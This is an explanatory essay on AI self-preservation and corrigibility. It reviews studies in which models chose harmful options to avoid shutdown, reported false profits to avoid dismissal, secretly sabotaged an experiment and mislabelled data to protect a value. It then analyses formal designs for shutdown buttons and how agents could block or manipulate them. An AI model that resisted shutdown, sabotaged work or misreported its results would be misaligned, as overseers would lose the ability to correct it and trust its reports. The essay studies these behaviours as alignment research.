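Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report far more alarming figures in *Survive at All Costs*. Their benchmark, SurvivalBench, contains 1,000 scenarios in which an AI must choose between an ethical option that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that preserves it. For example, an AI that allocates medical resources can secretly alter a competitor's test results. For each scenario, they asked 20 models to write "superficial thoughts" for users to see and hidden "inner thoughts" that guide their real actions,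 and to make a choice in each set of thoughts.

| Model | Harmful choice in "superficial thoughts" | Harmful choice in "inner thoughts" | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that many models conceal risky thoughts behind harmless answers. But the request for "inner thoughts" may itself create the difference between the two. An instruction to write a public version and a secret version suggests that they should differ, and in fiction the secret one is usually worse. Qwen3-30B-Thinking also produced a large difference, but its secret thoughts were harmless and its public answers were more harmful. That result is hard to explain as concealment, because a model has no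 obvious reason to hide good intentions.

Another of their results supports this doubt. When they asked three small models for just one decision, Qwen3-8B chose the harmful option 8.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% in its "inner thoughts". For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 4.1% and 45.9%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal models' real thoughts, and that the study's design "can effectively turn their responses into malicious ones".

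They also compared the "inner thoughts" with the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When Grok 4 made a harmful inner choice, its written reasoning supported that choice only 44% of the time. They take this as a warning that written reasoning can hide a model's intentions, but the harmful "inner thoughts" could equally have been a performance that didn't come from the reasoning.

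In the simpler version with one decision, adding a few sentences about the importance of the model's mission raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%, whereas adding sentences about its value to society raised it only to 14.6%. This is some evidence that the model was reasoning from its task. However, the sentences about the mission also included a claim that the model would become a "useless entity" once it was off, so they appealed to survival as well.

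In a separate case study, four models kept a fictional company's accounts and were told that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in two profitable years. In the third loss-making year, each reported a false profit in two to four of five runs. The task is closer to real work than a choice between two options, and no one suggested the fraud. But there were no losses to hide in the profitable years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal. A better comparison would include losses that put nobody's job at risk.

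InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, covers instrumental goals more broadly. They asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue such goals. Migliarini and colleagues group the benchmark with tests in which a model must choose between benefiting people and benefiting itself. Any of the four explanations could account for a selfish choice in such a test, or the model could be treating the question as artificial and picking the more interesting answer. Results from the two-role benchmark are partly reassuring about reinforcement learning, since the versions of Qwen that had learned to reason through it were less biased.

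### Training models on talk about survival

Researchers can test imitation more directly by changing a model's training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that differed in how it described AI. They then tested the models on questions with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would serve many goals.

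| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions matched to added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text. The fall to 6% on questions with no matching documents is strong evidence that small models learn how AIs are expected to behave and act accordingly. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Random guessing would produce the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the extra bad stories had no effect on the other questions. After further training, the model trained on extra bad stories behaved somewhat better than the one trained on ordinary text.

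The questions covered deception and flattery as well as survival, so the percentages don't measure self-preservation alone. The result also doesn't rule out a survival drive in larger models. If a model has learned from text that AIs fight to stay on, it could come to value staying on.

A small amount of further training can produce self-preserving talk. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small version of Qwen on answers that treated its continued operation as worth protecting. For instance, when the question was whether the model was alive, the training answer was that it wasn't biologically alive but that shutdown would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work. They tested the trained model in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events.

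The behaviour carried over to the new situations, most strongly when the training answers stated the model's own stake in continuing. In one conversation, the model was working on a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running. A judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused the work nor deceived anyone.

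The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so its behaviour isn't evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. It does show that a model can argue convincingly for its own survival after learning to write such arguments, without having worked out that survival would help with a task. A hospital that received such arguments from its assistant couldn't tell from their quality whether the assistant had worked this out or had only learned to write them.

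Training can also change models' attitudes to shutdown without addressing the subject directly. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which James Chua and colleagues trained models on first-person claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for lasting memory, although the training text mentioned neither. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. This is consistent with the models imitating a character, since fictional AIs that say they are conscious usually also fear death.

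Changing a model's character can also make it less harmful. De la Fuente and Conmy examined models that other researchers had trained to see the world in terms of impermanence. These models did less harm in the murder and data-theft versions of the 2025 scenarios, but further training on unrelated, harmless examples reduced the improvement. One model lost up to 88% of it, while another, which had first been trained on documents about impermanence, lost up to 39%. De la Fuente and Conmy ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, an attitude trained into a model may not last through later training on something else.

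### Results from mid-2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the 2025 study, reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its four main case studies use newer models and don't involve threats of shutdown. In a fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models never did so in 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used similar tactics in another scenario in which the agent faced shutdown.

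Another result is closer to goal preservation than to survival, because the model's own operation was never at stake. Claude Opus 4.8 had to label transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that the correct label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that the wrong label would have that effect, the rate fell to 3.3%. Confusion about what the label meant can't easily explain such a large change. The model seems to have reasoned about consequences and acted to protect a value in later models.

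Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and fitted some scenarios to particular models, so their figures can't rank developers or estimate how often models behave this way in real workplaces. The results do weaken the idea that models act against their operators mainly out of concern for their own survival. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* notes that Potter and colleagues have also studied cases in which models act to preserve a different model. A drive to preserve only oneself wouldn't explain that, but a learned concern for AIs in general might, and so might a story about loyalty.

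Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence's quality and direction rather than a probability. None of the studies did well on external validity, or how far results carry over to real use. They warned that good evidence on the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to get responsibly. The most realistic test of whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, for example, would have to give it a real chance to do so.

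## Whether an agent can be given reasons to accept shutdown

The most dangerous tests would matter less if designers could build agents with no reason to prevent a shutdown. People could then correct a wrong objective, so designers wouldn't have to get everything right the first time.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It must also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and build other agents only if they are corrigible too. Obeying a shutdown button is only part of this, but Soares and colleagues study it because it is a small, exact model of the wider problem.

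Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to block its shutdown button or lie about it than add penalties for doing so, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They think penalties would fail because an agent that still gains by misleading people has a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalties don't cover.

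### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown by having a robot maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

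For example, the hospital's assistant might be considering moving two nurses from the children's ward to the emergency department. It thinks the move is worth +10 to the managers with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that they know which. Its options are worth:

Act: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the managers will stop the move exactly when it would do harm. The assistant's own goal therefore gives it a reason to keep its off switch working.

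The same argument works for any beliefs about U. If the human is infallible, the value of deferring is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never lower than 0 or the ordinary average of U, and it is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

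Her decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever the action was worth, waiting would only give the assistant some chance of getting the value of 1 it could have had by acting.

Managers also make mistakes. If they choose wrongly at rate e, whether the move is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

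This is more than 1 as long as e is below about 0.46, so the assistant should defer even to managers who do only slightly better than a coin toss. But it becomes much less tolerant of mistakes as its confidence grows:

| Probability that the move is good | Act | Defer | Defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 0.04 |
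| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.002 |

An assistant that was certain of what people wanted would have no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. People sometimes want a machine that won't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

The kind of mistake also matters. If the managers never approve a harmful move but veto good ones at rate v, deferring is worth 7 − 7v in the first example, so the assistant should defer even if they veto up to six good moves in seven. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

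An assistant that was more uncertain than its evidence justified would be worse at choosing which actions to propose, so the table is not a reason to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excess uncertainty lowers the value a robot produces, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A hospital assistant that knew nothing about what managers wanted would defer reliably, but it would keep proposing bad rosters.

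### Mishearing, misreasoning and wrong assumptions

Deference also depends on the robot understanding the human's answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. If Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, so Rob will book without asking when m is above about 1.2%.

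Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so real systems will at best approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of failure makes it rational to reject free information in some situations. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case also sometimes avoid information, because it might mislead them. This is awkward for designers who use risk aversion to make agents cautious, as inverse reward design did to keep the robot off the lava.

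These objections remove the guarantee, but they don't show that agents would often refuse to defer. When deferring is worth 7 and acting is worth 1, small errors don't change the agent's choice. The objections matter most when the agent is confident and the gain from deferring is small, like Rob's half a point.

Wrong assumptions can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A correctly built AI learns from her advice. But one AI in ten has a plus sign in its reward function where there should be a minus, so it values the bad case at 54 instead of −50. It calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 in either case, so it ignores her advice and any instruction to shut down. The human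 therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2, so she would do better not to use the AI at all.

With a hard-wired switch, the game is again worth playing for the human. She advises the safe action and shuts down any AI that starts on the risky one, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The switch works even if the AI doesn't agree that she is right. But in another version of the game, the faulty AI can avoid the place where the switch operates, and the human faces the same losses as before.

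Designers could reply that a good agent should allow for such errors in its own reward function. Carey agrees that an agent uncertain about everything that could matter would be corrigible, but thinks nobody could build one. Reasoning about every possible value function is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which may contain mistakes. People need a shutdown button mainly for cases where other safeguards have failed, and those safeguards may include the agent's uncertainty.

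### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Suppose the hospital's assistant could instead disable its switch, study the managers for a month, and then decide about the nurses. If it would then misjudge the move at rate f, this plan is worth 7 − 13f, ignoring any loss from the delay. The assistant would therefore do better to stay on and learn from the managers than to let them decide whenever f is below e.

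*Problem of fully updated deference* generalises this objection. An agent that is unsure about its goal may accept shutdown because people know something it doesn't. But it could do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. It can foresee that point, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown now.

The agent's refusal to shut down would do people little harm if it had learned their true values, but it might learn something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it should shut down because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks for the colour, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain only about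 the colour, so learning the answer did not correct its mistaken belief that people wanted paperclips.

In the same post, Russell objects that this AI must have started by giving zero probability to everything people actually want. An AI that started with a broad range of possibilities would narrow them down gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if it never learned exactly what people want, a goal that gave them 99.9% of the possible value would probably be far better than what they could achieve unaided. Russell adds that continuing to observe is an action too, so if observing might harm people, for example by using scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask about that as well.

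Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a good AI but not a corrigible one, so if the designers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

Astral Codex Ten suggests the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests it could, because more data may not correct an AI's starting assumptions about which human choices are mistakes. Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if a nearly correct goal gives nearly all the value, which critics of simple goals deny.

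Uncertainty still seems useful for an agent that has a lot to learn and can't easily learn it without asking. Uncertainty would make the hospital's assistant easier to correct in its first months. But the assistant's reason to defer may weaken as it becomes more capable, which is when managers would have the most trouble stopping it by force.

### Private information

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system with equal probability. Only she knows which version it is. Her AI assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running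 the code is worth:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she allows it only with version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows the code is modern when the assistant waits, and she again allows it only with version 2.0. Legacy code gives 3 with version 1.0 and −1 with version 2.0, while modern code gives 0 and 5, so the average is 7/4.

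So even an assistant with the right goal can do better by bypassing its user, though she is perfectly rational. Giving her more information doesn't always make the assistant more likely to defer to her. In a version with three operating systems, the assistant always waits for her decision when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, under the best plan it runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

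If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, always waiting becomes an optimal plan again. But Garber and colleagues construct games with partial communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In all these games the assistant shares the human's goal, so she benefits on average when it doesn't wait, even though she loses control. But she may be unable to tell an assistant that bypasses her for good reasons from one with a wrong objective. The hospital might therefore prefer an assistant that always waits, and accept an average of 1 instead of 7/4.

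### Compensating an agent for shutdown

The alternative to making an agent uncertain is to change how much the agent values shutdown. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being blown up, so that it would gain nothing from taking control of either.

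A fixed payment for shutdown is hard to get right. If the hospital's assistant expects 100 from its normal work and 20 from being shut down, it has a reason to block the button. If shutdown is worth 150, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment adjusts itself:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

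U_N is the utility of normal work, U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down properly, and a is what the agent did beforehand. The correction f(a) is the value the agent expects from U_N if nobody presses the button, minus the value it expects from U_S if somebody does. With this correction, the agent always expects the same value in both cases. In the earlier calculation, the agent gained by resisting when q(p − p₀) was greater than c. The correction makes p₀ equal to p, so q(p − p₀) is zero and the agent would give up nothing to avoid shutdown.

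Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up any to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would take an extra minute. The agent skips this step, however heavily U_S penalises machines that keep running, because f(a) offsets the penalty.

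The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, its expected value from just watching is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the "unpressed" case is worth 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, but they expect the machinery problem to be harder.

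Indifference is attractive because the agent does its ordinary work as well as before. But it doesn't prepare for shutdown, because until someone presses the button it behaves as if nobody ever will. The hospital's assistant wouldn't write handover notes, even if its replacement was due on Friday. Designers would also have to define a proper shutdown, which is difficult for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building.

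The theorems concern an agent whose utility function designers can write down and correct, and a language model has no such function to edit. Designers could compensate the model during training for rewards it loses when someone interrupts it, but the theorems don't establish that the trained model would be indifferent to interruption, let alone that it would stay indifferent in new situations.

### Preferences between lives of the same length

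Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* which suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to one formula. They apply to agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions, listed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agents' preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. The agents also prefer higher chances of better results, satisfy a weak form of the independence axiom, and plan by reasoning backwards from their last choice. Such an agent acts on its preference between what it expects if the shutdown button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. If it thinks it can do more good by running, as many agents plausibly would, it favours preventing shutdown.

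An agent exactly indifferent to being shut down would be safe, but a slightly more productive future would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and a slightly less productive one would give it a reason to seek it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will also sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button, which is a problem for a hospital that wants an assistant to plan years ahead.

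Thornley proposes training agents to lack a preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. This is a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, so slightly improving one option needn't make the agent prefer it. The agent still has preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it can do useful work.

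Suppose the hospital's assistant will run for three days if the managers press the button and for a month if they don't, and there is a 50% chance that they press it. The assistant can cut that chance to 10% by blocking the button, but the effort means it will help one fewer patient in either case.

| Patients helped | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button |
|---|---|---|
| If it runs for a month | 100 | 99 |
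| If it runs for three days | 10 | 9 |
| Average, using each plan's probabilities | 55 | 90 |

An agent that maximises average utility across the possible lengths of time before shutdown blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each length, and blocking is worse at both lengths. To behave this way, the agent must lack a preference between different lengths and also be unwilling to give anything up to shift probability from one length to another.

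In 2024, Thornley and several colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could make a run longer or shorter. The agents were rewarded for collecting a large share of the coins available in a run of the length they chose, but the reward shrank if they kept choosing the same length. As a simplified example, suppose an agent collects every coin it can in four runs, and each repeat of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. An agent that always chooses long runs gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44, while one that chooses long or short runs at random with equal probability gets about 3.71 on average. The agents in the experiment learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively.

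This result is encouraging because it shows that a reward can produce the pattern of choices Thornley wants, at least in very simple agents. But an agent that chooses at random how long to run might still give something up to run longer. A language model could learn to choose randomly in training tasks and still block a real shutdown, if it had learned a rule about those tasks rather than a general lack of preference about how long it runs.

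The design also has a drawback in ordinary use. An assistant that won't give anything up to prevent shutdown won't do so when the shutdown is accidental either, so people or other software would have to renew its server contract. The assistant also lacks a preference only between futures of different lengths. If the managers changed its objective without switching it off, the futures with and without the change would have the same length, so it could prefer to keep its old objective. To avoid this, the managers would have to shut it down before retraining it.

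### An agent whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI only one final goal, to be shut down. They argue that designers could potentially do this with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some dangerous forms of instrumental convergence. An agent with this goal has little use for wealth or long-term survival, except as a means to being shut down.

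People would get useful work from an agent whose goal is to be shut down by offering shutdown in return. A hospital, for example, could promise to switch its assistant off once it had produced next month's roster. The agent would also serve as a trip wire. If the assistant became able to break into the computer that controls its switch, it would do so to shut itself down, and the managers would learn what it could do before it did anything worse.

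The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that the AI might manipulate people into switching it off. If honest work on the roster gives the assistant a 90% chance of shutdown and threatening patients gives it 99%, it has a reason to threaten them. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can solve this. One way would be to make the switch easier for a dangerous AI to reach than any means of hurting people, so that it would never need to make threats. But the switch would also have to be too hard for an ordinary AI to reach, or that AI would shut itself down without producing the hospital's roster.

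The goal would also need careful wording. An AI that only wants to be off once has nothing left to do after shutdown, but one that wants to stay off forever might first try to prevent people from turning it on again, which could require a great deal of power.

This design loses the most usefulness on long jobs. An assistant that wants to finish as soon as possible has no reason to care whether the hospital runs well afterwards, so managers would have to check all its work before paying. The loss is simpler in Carey's game, where a large enough reward for shutting down leads both a correctly built AI and a faulty one to shut down, and the human gets nothing from either.

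Designers would also have to train a language model to have shutdown as its goal. If completing a roster always led to shutdown during training, the model might learn to pursue the goal of completing rosters instead. It would then behave well until someone tried to switch it off before it had finished a roster.

### Putting obedience first

Designers could rank accepting shutdown above the task instead of balancing the two. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an agent separately on deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. Each score counts for so much more than those listed after it that success at the task can't make up for disobedience.

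In the file-deletion game, such an assistant would always wait, because it ranks deferring above getting the files deleted. This guarantee would lower the average result by 3/4 of a point, from 7/4 to 1. A limit on impact would reduce performance more in a job whose whole purpose is to change something, such as reorganising an emergency department.

Deciding how strict the ranking should be is also difficult. Suppose the task is worth at most 1 and obedience is worth 10. The assistant would never openly disobey for the sake of the task, but it would accept a one-percentage-point greater risk of failing to obey, an expected loss of 0.1, if that improved its task score by 0.2. An absolute ranking would rule this out, but any tiny improvement in the chance of obeying would then take priority over all the patients, and the assistant might spend its time testing the switch. Soares and colleagues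 gave a similar warning about agents that preserve their shutdown behaviour at all costs.

A proof about ranked scores applies to a trained model only if the model chooses its actions by those scores. Developers would have to train it to recognise deference from examples, and the deference score would be another proxy. A capable model might find ways to score well for deference while denying people a real choice, for example by telling them only what would lead them to approve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect compliance with shutdown depended on a ranking in its prompt. It is much harder to establish that a model has learned such a ranking and would keep to it when disobedience offered a large gain.
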